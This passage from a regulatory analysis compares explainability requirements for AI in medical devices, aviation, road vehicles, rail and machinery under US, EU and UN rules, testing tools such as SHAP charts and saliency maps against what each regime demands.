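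The limits on inputs and recommendations already exclude many products. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive is a device too, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

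For independent review, the FDA recommends that developers show the professional:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies;
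- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

A developer could print most of this once in a manual, since only the information about the individual patient changes from case to case. The FDA adds that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's record to the criteria in a practice guideline. Developers may choose another approach if it still allows independent review, and some may need to test with users that it does.

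In the statute, "basis" could mean the evidence behind the software's recommendation, such as the studies and validation data, or the steps by which the software reached it. The FDA's recommendations cover some of both. They apply however complex or proprietary the software is, and machine learning is among the approaches a developer may describe, so a neural network that reads health records isn't excluded in principle. But unlike software that follows a guideline, a neural network can't show every step behind its recommendation.

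The explanations in the FDA's approved examples do not look much like the output of XAI methods. One program uses age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up options for patients with chronic lung disease. It compares the patient with similar people in its database and points out days with missing step counts. Another recommends treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the guideline criteria. By contrast, a program that ranks depression treatments from a database of studies fails, partly because it does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies closest to the patient. Feature attribution would not provide these references.

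Urgent uses cannot qualify. The FDA reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. A program that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm remains a device, however well it explains the alarm. Urgency also limits the FDA's leniency towards software that gives a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a care pathway, but it does oversee one that does the same for acute back pain after an injury. Excluding urgent uses is one of the more realistic rules on explanation in the laws discussed so far, because it takes account of whether anyone can use the explanation. Article 14 of the AI Act has no similar rule about time.

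### Testing a SHAP chart and a saliency map

One of the FDA's failing examples is a useful test for SHAP. The software reads a patient's record, including the findings of her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labelling states its purpose, users and outputs, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still classifies it as a device, for three reasons. The professional cannot tell which information the software uses. The developer does not say whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity. Nothing shows which "key variables" influenced the recommendations.

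A SHAP chart could supply the key variables. Suppose the model's average score for recommending an extra ultrasound scan is 0.10 and one patient scores 0.30. The chart might attribute 0.09 of the difference to dense breast tissue, 0.07 to family history and 0.04 to age. This helps her doctor review the recommendation, because the doctor can see that family history raised the score and may know that the record of it is wrong.

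The chart doesn't show how the model combined these facts, at what score it recommends a scan, or whether the developer tested the model on women with dense breasts. If the record contains no family history and the software fills in a typical value, the chart will give that value a share like any other, unless the developer adds a warning. Documents and a better display could supply the missing information, so the chart might form part of an adequate explanation, but it is not adequate by itself.

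A chart of how much each input contributed to the model's output may not be faithful to the model. Age and breast density, for example, are correlated, and the common shortcut of treating inputs as independent can misstate their contributions. The guidance does not recommend measuring the chart's faithfulness. Exempt software needs no clearance, so the developer alone decides before sale whether its explanation is good enough. An explanation that qualifies software for an exemption can therefore receive less outside scrutiny than one attached to a regulated device.

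Software that computes a saliency map for an X-ray analyses a medical image, which rules out the exemption before the question of independent review arises. For example, the FDA classifies a program that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses their severity as a device. Even a perfectly faithful map would not change that. The table shows how well both displays would meet the FDA's recommendations on independent review if those applied.

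| Information the FDA recommends | SHAP chart | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Missing | Missing |
| Inputs and their required quality | Names inputs, but not their required quality | Shows the image, but not its required quality |
| Development data and study results | Missing | Missing |
| How the logic applied to this patient | Size of each input's share, but no rule | Location of influential regions, but not what the network made of them |
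| Missing or corrupted inputs | Missing unless the developer adds a warning | Missing unless the developer adds a warning |

### What a regulated device must show

Manufacturers commonly obtain clearance through a 510(k) submission, which must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The older device need not contain AI, so it may have no model to explain, but the new device must have the same intended use and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

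Under the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), manufacturers of AI devices should submit a description of each model that is detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. The description covers the architecture, inputs, training methods and thresholds, which is much more than a hospital or a patient would normally receive. It explains how the developer made the model, but someone who rebuilt the X-ray network from it would still be unable to say why the network gave one patient a probability of 0.80.

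Performance evidence matters most. The manufacturer should set the study plan and success criteria in advance, report confidence intervals, and break down results by patient group, site and equipment. Depending on the intended use, the study can test the model alone or compare clinicians working with and without it. For an X-ray model that serves as a second reader, radiologists might read the same films in both conditions. If they do better with the software, the study supports the product as a whole, but it can't show whether the heat map helped unless another group of radiologists uses the same software with the map switched off.

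The FDA also relies on performance tests to detect false cues. It warns that a model may use a demographic variable, or something correlated with one, because patients from one group happened to have more disease in the training data. It recommends diverse test data and separate results for subgroups, not an inspection of the model's reasoning. Such tests can detect a false cue without any XAI method. If the X-ray network depends on one hospital's marker, its accuracy should fall on films from hospitals that don't print it. But testing on films with the same markers would not reveal the problem, while a faithful heat map might.

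Labelling has to tell clinicians how to use the device safely. The FDA's draft guidance recommends explaining what the output means, where the data came from, how well the device performs and what its limitations are. The label should also explain any extra metrics or visualisations the product displays. If users can turn a feature such as a heat map on or off, the manufacturer should describe how this could affect their decisions.

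Human factors evidence shows whether people can use the product correctly. The manufacturer has to test with users any task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. It may choose to evaluate the usability of other tasks, for example by checking whether clinicians can find and apply the information they need. The FDA concedes that it may not be feasible to explain a deep neural network so that a user completely understands the basis for a recommendation, and that users may therefore be unable to verify the recommendation easily. Unlike the exemption, clearance doesn't depend on the clinician being able to check the software's reasoning.

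An appendix to the draft comes close to requiring validated explanations, recommending that manufacturers validate explanations and visualisations "through appropriate testing". The FDA accepts that explanation tools can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in it, but warns that they could "significantly mislead users" unless developers design and validate them well for their target users. The recommendation applies only to manufacturers that choose to offer an explanation, and it sets no measure or threshold. Its emphasis on target users suggests usability tests, so a manufacturer might show that radiologists understand its heat map without checking whether the map reflects how the network works.

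Confidence is also a doubtful measure of success. The FDA mentions that suitable transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. That increase would be desirable only if the device were accurate.

The guidance is not yet final. The FDA published the draft in January 2025. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two large trade associations called it partly redundant with existing guidance in April 2025. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that completing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Even the final version will consist of recommendations, but the underlying legal duties on labelling and marketing submissions already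 bind manufacturers.

A separate US rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools in electronic health records. The federal health-IT office completed it in December 2023. It requires developers of certified record systems to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, inputs, training data and the results of any external validation. Like the documentation the FDA recommends for independent review, these facts mostly describe the tool rather than explain a particular patient's score. In December 2025 the office proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider deregulation. That would weaken one of the few duties that give hospitals information about tools the FDA doesn't review.

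### The discussion paper on generative AI

Language models complicate these rules because they can answer an open-ended range of questions and write a reason for every answer. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with questions for the public. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and that it does not state what evidence manufacturers will need.

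The central idea of the FDA's discussion paper is to evaluate a generative AI medical device somewhat as doctors are evaluated, with examinations followed by practice under observation. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that sells regulatory services to manufacturers, lists ten areas for the examinations, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's permitted scope, clinical knowledge, and consistent performance across patient groups. Explanation is not one of the ten. The closest areas are calibration, where false confidence counts as a safety failure, and communication, which includes whether the device encourages automation bias.

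Both tests are relevant to written reasons. A device whose reasons sound certain when the evidence is contested would do badly on calibration, and one whose fluent arguments persuade clinicians to accept wrong answers should do badly on communication. But a device could pass both tests even if its stated reasons played no part in producing its answers. To check for that, evaluators would need to change something in the model or its input and see whether the answer and the stated reason change together.

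Explanation also matters in assessing risk. The paper rates a function by how strongly it directs or takes action and by the harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics notes that a function for patients may receive a higher harm rating because patients cannot check its output. The exemption for decision-support software rests on the same idea, that an output is less dangerous when its user can judge it independently. The paper also discourages claiming the exemption by adding "talk to your doctor", since this does not make an instruction to the patient any less directive.

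Many manufacturers will build on a language model that another company trained, and may know little about it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which manufacturers could then cite in their own submissions. According to Innolitics, these files could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures in health care. The regulator would see this information, but the manufacturer and the clinician would not necessarily see it.

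In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a narrow product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol. If the protocol makes the medical decision, people can read the rules behind that decision even though they cannot read how the language model works.

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, finds no sign that the FDA wants a separate evidence standard for generative AI and states that formal policy could be months or years away. When RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published its report *GenAI*, the FDA had received more than 500 comments, which offered competing advice.

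### EU device law and the dispute over double regulation

The EU Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) does not mention AI and contains no duty to explain an individual output. It requires software to perform repeatably, reliably and as intended. Manufacturers must develop the software according to the state of the art, which includes risk management, verification and validation. They must also support their claims with a clinical evaluation and reduce the risk of user error as far as possible.

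The technical file has to describe the device's principles of operation and its mode of action, "scientifically demonstrated if necessary". The phrase suits a drug-coated stent or a laser much better than a neural network. Someone could read it as requiring the manufacturer to show how a network reaches its results, but the manufacturer could reasonably answer that its software recognises image patterns learned from labelled X-rays, which would describe the principle without explaining any particular diagnosis.

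The instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the target patients and users, the expected clinical benefits, the performance and the remaining risks. A radiologist could learn from them how often an X-ray model misses pneumonia. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act add duties on interpreting outputs and human oversight.

Most diagnostic software comes under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, and devices in that class need the outside assessment that triggers the AI Act's high-risk rules.

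In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The Act's explanation duties would then apply to manufacturers only through rules that the Commission wrote under device law. The amendments to the Act that Parliament and the Council signed in July 2026 moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

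One probable reason for the different treatment is the separate bill, which let lawmakers leave the question to the wider revision of device law. Another is that the Machinery Regulation of 2023 already contains provisions on machine learning in safety functions, while the older device regulation has none. For medical devices, the July amendments instead rely on the Commission's 2027 review of requirements that product law already covers. Parliament and the Council had not yet approved the proposal to move devices to Section B when they signed those amendments.

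Manufacturers, including members of the trade association MedTech Europe, complain that the AI Act and medical device law overlap. Both require risk management, technical documentation, evidence of performance and monitoring after sale, but in different terms and eventually under different standards. The company behind the X-ray model may have to demonstrate its accuracy once as clinical performance and again as an AI requirement. The burden is heaviest for small companies, because preparing the evidence costs the same however little they sell. The AI Act allows a single technical file and includes its requirements in the device assessment, which avoids a second procedure but doesn't reconcile the two sets of terms.

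The best argument for keeping both laws is that they do not fully overlap. A notified body that checks compliance only with the device regulation can ask whether the software is accurate and its risks are acceptable, but it has no clear legal ground for asking whether a radiologist can interpret the output or has what they need to overrule it. If medical devices moved to Section B, patients and hospitals would have to wait for new rules on these points, and the Commission might write weaker ones.

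The manufacturers' complaint about duplication is weak for explanation, because device law contains almost nothing that Articles 13 and 14 could duplicate. Their case is much stronger for risk management and performance evidence. The Commission could remove the repetition there in its 2027 review and keep the duties on interpretation and oversight.

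## Explanation requirements for cars, aircraft and trains

Cars, aircraft and trains all fall under Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's explanation duties apply to them only through each sector's own rules. Europe's aviation regulator has drafted detailed explainability objectives for machine learning. Road-vehicle regulators rely on safety cases, tests, recorded data and incident reports, and a manufacturer can satisfy them without describing how a neural network reached a decision. Rail authorities still apply standards written for conventional software.

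### EASA's objectives for pilots, developers and investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), it defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Of the paper's 19 explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09 are for developers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and EXP-10 to EXP-19 are for end users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

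If a company seeks approval for an assistant that recommends a diversion airport when a passenger falls ill, the company should work out which outputs the pilots need explained (EXP-10), present the explanations clearly (EXP-11) and make them relevant enough for the pilots to judge whether the recommendation is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might include the system's goal, its data sources, any trade-off between cost and risk, and "the weight given to each factor".

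The last item nearly describes feature attribution. A SHAP chart could show the pilots that weather counted for more than distance to a hospital. It would not show which weather report the system used, although EASA calls it fundamental that both pilots work from the same sources.

EXP-13 to EXP-16 cover how detailed explanations should be and when the system should give them. An experienced pilot under time pressure needs a short explanation, a novice in a quiet phase of flight can use a longer one, and either should be able to ask for more. The crew should know before the system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, so the system can give it afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learned about the system in training as a "latent" explanation that they can draw on in flight. EASA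 leaves the timing to the applicant, whereas the FDA denies its exemption to software for urgent situations.

Under EXP-17, the applicant "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output that matters to the user's task. No other transport rule discussed here comes as close to requiring validated explanations. But EASA does not define validity, and it suggests ways to meet EXP-11 to EXP-16 but not EXP-17. An applicant might alter the inputs and check whether the explanation predicts how the output changes, or might just ask a few experienced pilots whether the explanations sound right, which would test only plausibility.

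Under EXP-18 and EXP-19, pilots should have procedures to follow when the system warns of low confidence or conditions outside its design limits, and they should learn of unsafe conditions in time to act.

Developers, certifiers and investigators need more detailed explanations. The applicant should identify these people (EXP-01), what they need explained (EXP-02) and which methods meet that need (EXP-03). The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect leftover bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. One reason EASA gives for wanting explanations is to establish causal relationships between a model's inputs and outputs.

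EASA names saliency maps and local approximation, the family that includes LIME, only as examples for image networks. Neither can show that a system has no unintended behaviour. That claim covers every input the system could meet in service, whereas a saliency map explains a single output. Testing has a similar limit, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes formal verification as one response and cites a program called Reluplex, which researchers used to prove ten properties of early neural networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Such a proof covers all inputs in a defined range, but it applies only to properties that someone thought to specify and does not explain individual outputs.

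EXP-04 to EXP-09 concern monitoring more than giving reasons. The system should indicate its confidence, check that its inputs and outputs stay within its design limits, and record the results. Under EXP-09, the applicant should also provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. For accident investigations, EASA expects enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to identify moments when cooperation between system and crew broke down, and on an aircraft the memory that stores this data should survive a crash.

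Such a recording doesn't have to contain the network's internal steps, but an investigator with the inputs and the exact model version can rerun the model and compute a heat map, a SHAP chart or any other explanation later. Good records are therefore more useful to the investigator than an explanation the system generated in flight by a single method.

The amount of explanation that end users need depends on how much authority the system has. The table gives EASA's levels and examples.

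| AI level | Example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Enhanced display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing cockpit-design rules |
| 1B, help with decisions | Recommended diversion route | Enough to support a human decision |
| 2A, cooperation | Automatic configuration for landing | Feedback on what the system decides and does |
| 2B, collaboration | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate towards a common goal |
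| 3A, supervised autonomy | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B, full autonomy | Flight without a human operator | None, because there is no end user |

Developers, certifiers and investigators need explanations at every level, and EASA expects to scale the objectives for these explanations mainly by how dangerous a failure would be. Aviation engineers assign software an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at level A or B, even with a convincing explanation. It also concedes that applicants may not always be able to open the "black box", and requires them to contain the remaining risk by other means when they can't.

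### The status of the aviation rules

The concept paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA intended it as a basis for formal rules and published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, quotes EASA as calling operational explainability a key element. The proposal's requirements vary with the system's authority and safety impact, and it prohibits safety-related systems from learning in service.

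These specifications need a second proposal to connect them to existing aviation regulations. EASA's list of recent work for a September 2026 conference does not include one (EASA, 2026). Its newest document is a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning. The consultation on it closed on 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026).

The amendments of July 2026 extend the Commission's duty to take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new text, which adds the duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, including those on air operations and aerodromes. Lawmakers called this a technical correction. The duty applies only to AI systems that are safety components. Its wording, "taken into account", is also weaker than the wording for machinery,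 which says the Commission must ensure by a fixed date that its rules reflect the requirements. A future aviation rule could therefore contain a weaker version of EXP-17, or omit it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation if people cannot understand or track their processing. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, including some that EASA is prepared to accept. The association's demand that AI meet the same standards as other aircraft systems is harder to dismiss. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers trace each requirement through the design to the code and back. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that this tracing fails for a neural network, because no requirement specifies its individual weights.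 The paper also objects that networks are not deterministic, which is less convincing because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for machine learning in aircraft. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, it was still in development in June 2026, with a target date of December 2026.

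The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The roadmap distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning afterwards, and recommends gaining experience with low-risk uses first. It relies heavily on industry standards and has no list of explainability objectives like EASA's, so what the FAA eventually requires may depend a good deal on the joint standard.

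### What road-vehicle rules require instead

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. The first, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals, including EU members. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it takes effect only when a country writes it into national law.

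Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the text on 30 July 2026. The regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of that notice.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system and to test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The manufacturer must document a safety case for the whole driving task, then monitor and report on its vehicles after sale. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that both UN texts rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global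 Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the text sets no single performance threshold.

This gives manufacturers freedom over both design and evidence. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) calls the approach technology-neutral. A manufacturer can put a heat map in its safety case to support a claim that the car recognises pedestrians by their shape, or rely on detection rates from thousands of test scenes. But an assessor has no pass mark to apply and has to find the weak points in the argument unaided. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are the beginning of a framework and not definitive validation of the technology.

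The EU already had similar rules in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which lets national authorities approve fully automated vehicles after auditing the manufacturer's safety management and documentation and testing the vehicle. Manufacturers must report safety-relevant occurrences once the vehicles are in use. An authority can ask how the system handles a given hazard, but the regulation does not require an explanation of each decision.

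US federal law does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but include no test of a computer's driving decisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after vehicles are sold, by investigating defects and seeking recalls. In 2021 it also ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance, and it relaxed the order in 2025. A company can complete a crash report, which describes the circumstances and the damage, without knowing why the software acted as it did.

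Two voluntary standards come closer to addressing the causes of a mistake. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a component failing, such as when low sun degrades a camera's view. Developers look for "triggering conditions", which are features of a scene that lead to hazardous behaviour, and reduce the risk from known and unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies similar thinking to AI components and calls for the equivalent of a safety case, with evidence about the training data, the tests and performance in use. Neither standard prescribes an XAI method, but such methods may help developers find triggering conditions by showing what caused an output.

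Data recorders in cars store events and measurements but not the reasons for what the car did. New cars in the EU must have an event data recorder, which saves values such as speed and braking from about five seconds before a crash. It typically triggers when the speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Even very hard braking changes the speed by only about 5 km/h in that time, so the recorder may save nothing when a car brakes needlessly without hitting anything. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a second recorder. It logs the date and time of events such as activation of the system, requests for the driver to take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre, but it need not store camera data.

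### What rail rules imply for learned components

Rail law contains no explainability objectives. Under Regulation (EU) 402/2013, anyone who makes a significant change to the railway must identify the hazards and show that the risks are acceptable, and an independent body assesses the work. They can show that the risks are acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the change with a similar system already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Few established codes cover neural networks that detect obstacles on the track, and hardly any comparable systems exist, so the risk has to be estimated explicitly.

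The regulation sets a target of no more than one failure per billion operating hours for a technical failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident. Testing alone can't demonstrate such a rate. To be 95% confident of meeting the target, an operator would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with 1,000 trains running day and night.

Engineers avoid this problem in conventional software by relying on a disciplined development process. The European standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, requires developers to trace requirements through design, code and tests. This creates the same obstacle for neural networks as DO-178C does. EN 50128 listed artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and advised against that use at all four safety integrity levels.

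Engineers therefore have a strong reason to keep learned components away from safety-critical functions, or to put conventional protection around those components. A camera network might warn a driver about an obstacle while an ordinary train protection system enforces signals and speed limits. This works less well for a driverless train on an open line, because the protection system cannot detect a fallen tree. An explanation method might help engineers discover that the network confuses trees with shadows, but the assessor would still need evidence of how often the network fails.

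### A car that brakes for no visible reason

Suppose an automated car driving at 60 km/h on a clear road brakes hard as it approaches a bridge, and the driver behind only just avoids a collision. The passengers see nothing in the way. Nobody knows yet that the car's camera network misclassified the bridge's shadow as a stationary vehicle.

To find the cause, the manufacturer's engineers need the sensor data from just before the braking and the exact software version. Replaying the data might show that the network reported a stationary vehicle with a confidence of 0.70 and that the planning software braked in response. A saliency map for that detection could then highlight the shadow. If the map is faithful, it shows the engineers where to look, but it covers only the camera network, so it would not help if a radar echo from the bridge had caused the braking.

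Engineers can run a stronger test by editing the shadow out of the recording and rerunning the software. If the car no longer brakes, the shadow was necessary for the braking in that scene, which is causal evidence about the system. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation in which the engineers chose the change. They would have to repeat the test with other bridges and at other times of day to learn how common the problem is.

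The table lists what the manufacturer must be able to show under each set of rules. The two ISO standards bind the manufacturer only if it has chosen or agreed to follow them.

| Rules | What the manufacturer must be able to show | Can an XAI method supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| UN texts of 2026 | A safety case that covers the risk of needless braking, and monitoring of vehicles in use | Only as supporting evidence |
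| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Audited safety management, test results and reports of safety-relevant occurrences | Only as supporting evidence |
| US federal law | Compliance with equipment standards, crash reports where they apply, and answers to NHTSA in a defect investigation | No, though it may help to find a defect |
| ISO 21448 | Which conditions trigger needless braking, and that the remaining risk is acceptable | Partly: a saliency map can suggest a trigger, and edited scenes can confirm it |
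| ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument, with evidence from data and tests, that the network is safe enough | Partly: it can reveal gaps in the data but cannot show that none remain |

In the United States, the near miss would not count as a crash, so the manufacturer would not have to file a crash report. NHTSA might hear of the problem only from owners. It opened an investigation in February 2022 after 354 complaints that Tesla cars had braked unexpectedly.

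The manufacturer can run the replay only if it chose to save the sensor data, because neither of the recorders described above has to preserve the camera images. EASA's recording objective would be more useful, since it calls for data that let investigators reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs. Applying it to cars would mean storing far more data, much of it showing other people on the road, and lawmakers would have to weigh that against privacy.

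Even a correct explanation would not show whether the car is safe enough. The manufacturer could prevent this incident by having the car brake only at a confidence of 0.80 or more, but the car would then not brake for a real stationary vehicle that the network detected with a confidence of 0.75. The safety case has to justify the chosen threshold with the rates of needless braking and missed vehicles, which come from tests and driving records.

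## Explanation requirements for machinery and industrial control

Unlike the rules for cars and trains, the EU's new machinery law requires manufacturers to design some machines to communicate to operators what they are about to do and why. It also requires some machines to record data on their safety decisions. Both requirements apply only to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, a term the law does not define. Engineers in factories, power stations and chemical plants rely less on explanations than on conventional safety systems that limit what a learned component can do.

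### The Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Annex III contains the health and safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before sale, and Annex IV lists the contents of the technical file. The table shows the provisions in the EU's consolidated text under which someone receives information about a machine's software or behaviour.

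| Provision | Recipient | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, 1.1.6(g) | Operator | Planned actions and the reasons for them |
| Annex III, 1.2.1 | National authority, on request | Data on safety decisions, kept for one year |
| Annex III, 1.2.1 | National authority, on request | Log of interventions and versions of safety software, kept for five years |
| Annex III, 3.2.4 | Remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine | Its operation, movement and position, with alerts about danger |
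| Annex IV(m) | National authority, on request | Source code or programming logic of safety software |
| Annex IV(n) | Technical file | Capabilities, limitations, data and testing of sensor-based safety systems, "where appropriate" |

Suppose a robot arm hands parts to a worker and uses a camera network to detect people. Under section 1.1.6(g), the manufacturer must, where relevant, adapt the robot to communicate its planned actions in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". A screen or voice could meet this duty with a message like "Moving left to fetch the next part. Slowing down because you are close." The robot's planning software supplies that reason and often follows rules that engineers wrote, so the manufacturer may not need an XAI method. A heat map from the camera network would be a poor choice because the worker could not study it while handling parts. Section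 1.7.1.1 also prohibits overloading the operator with information.

The manufacturer could test the messages by asking workers to predict the robot's next movement. That would show whether workers understand the messages, but not whether the messages are true. Section 1.1.6(g) mentions only comprehensibility. If the robot slowed down because a motor was overheating, but the screen gave the worker's position as the reason, the message would be comprehensible but false.

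The duty is also narrow, because it concerns planned actions and is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. A worker struck by a robot can't use the duty to demand an explanation of the accident.

The recording duty is more useful after an accident. Section 1.2.1 requires the control system to enable recording of data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems. A log stating only that the robot detected a person at 14:03 and stopped would record the decision but little of the process. A better log would include the camera images, the network's output and confidence, the command to the motors and the exact software version. Engineers could then replay the event and apply any explanation method, as with the aircraft recordings that EASA recommends.

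Storage is an obstacle, since one camera producing 5 megabits of compressed video per second fills about 20 terabytes in a year. Manufacturers will be tempted to save images only when the network detects someone, but such a log would omit the most dangerous failure, in which the network does not detect a person. The Regulation does not specify how much data is enough. It also reserves the data for showing a national authority that the machine complies, so this provision gives an injured worker no right to see it.

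Both duties depend on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the Regulation doesn't define the term and argues that it covers more than many technologists assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that keep learning after sale, while on a wide reading it includes any behaviour learned in training, even if the manufacturer froze the network before sale. The general principles of Annex III favour the narrow reading, because they require manufacturers to consider how the machine is meant to evolve over its lifetime. But safety engineers strongly prefer frozen networks, so the narrow reading would exempt most of the learned safety components that manufacturers are likely to sell, even though a frozen network is just as hard to understand as one that still learns.

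The definition also affects costs. According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must always assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. For other devices that detect people, the manufacturer can do its own assessment if it follows a suitable harmonised standard.

### What the 2026 amendments carry over and leave out

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council removed machinery from the direct reach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation and apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect:

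- Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes the duties on technical documentation, logging, interpretable outputs and human oversight;
- Article 17, on the provider's quality management system;
- Article 19, on keeping the logs that the system generates;
- Article 72, on monitoring the system after sale;
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents.

The requirements of Articles 13 and 14 should therefore apply to the robot in some form. How much of them will apply is uncertain, because the Commission must "reflect" them but need not copy them. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, the effect will depend on the precise content of the delegated acts.

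Article 86, the right to an explanation, is not on the list, but this changes little for the robot because the right never covered machines that became high-risk through product law. If the robot's software also rated how fast each person worked, that function could count as an employment use under Annex III of the AI Act. A worker who lost a promotion because of the rating might then have a right to an explanation, but a worker injured by the robot would not.

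The omission of Article 26 matters more. That article requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, and employers to inform workers before using one in the workplace. These duties would not fit easily into the Machinery Regulation, which mainly addresses manufacturers and sellers. General workplace safety law already requires employers to consult workers about new technology, which may make up for part of the omission.

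Few machines may be affected at first. The UK government believes that relatively few currently meet the high-risk threshold, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law applies. To meet the threshold, a machine must contain an AI safety component and be on the Machinery Regulation's list for outside assessment.

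Between January 2027 and the start of the delegated acts, manufacturers have to work with the Machinery Regulation's original text. They may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that high-risk AI complies, but those standards are late. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that harmonised machinery standards on AI were not available either.

### Functional safety and the need to specify behaviour

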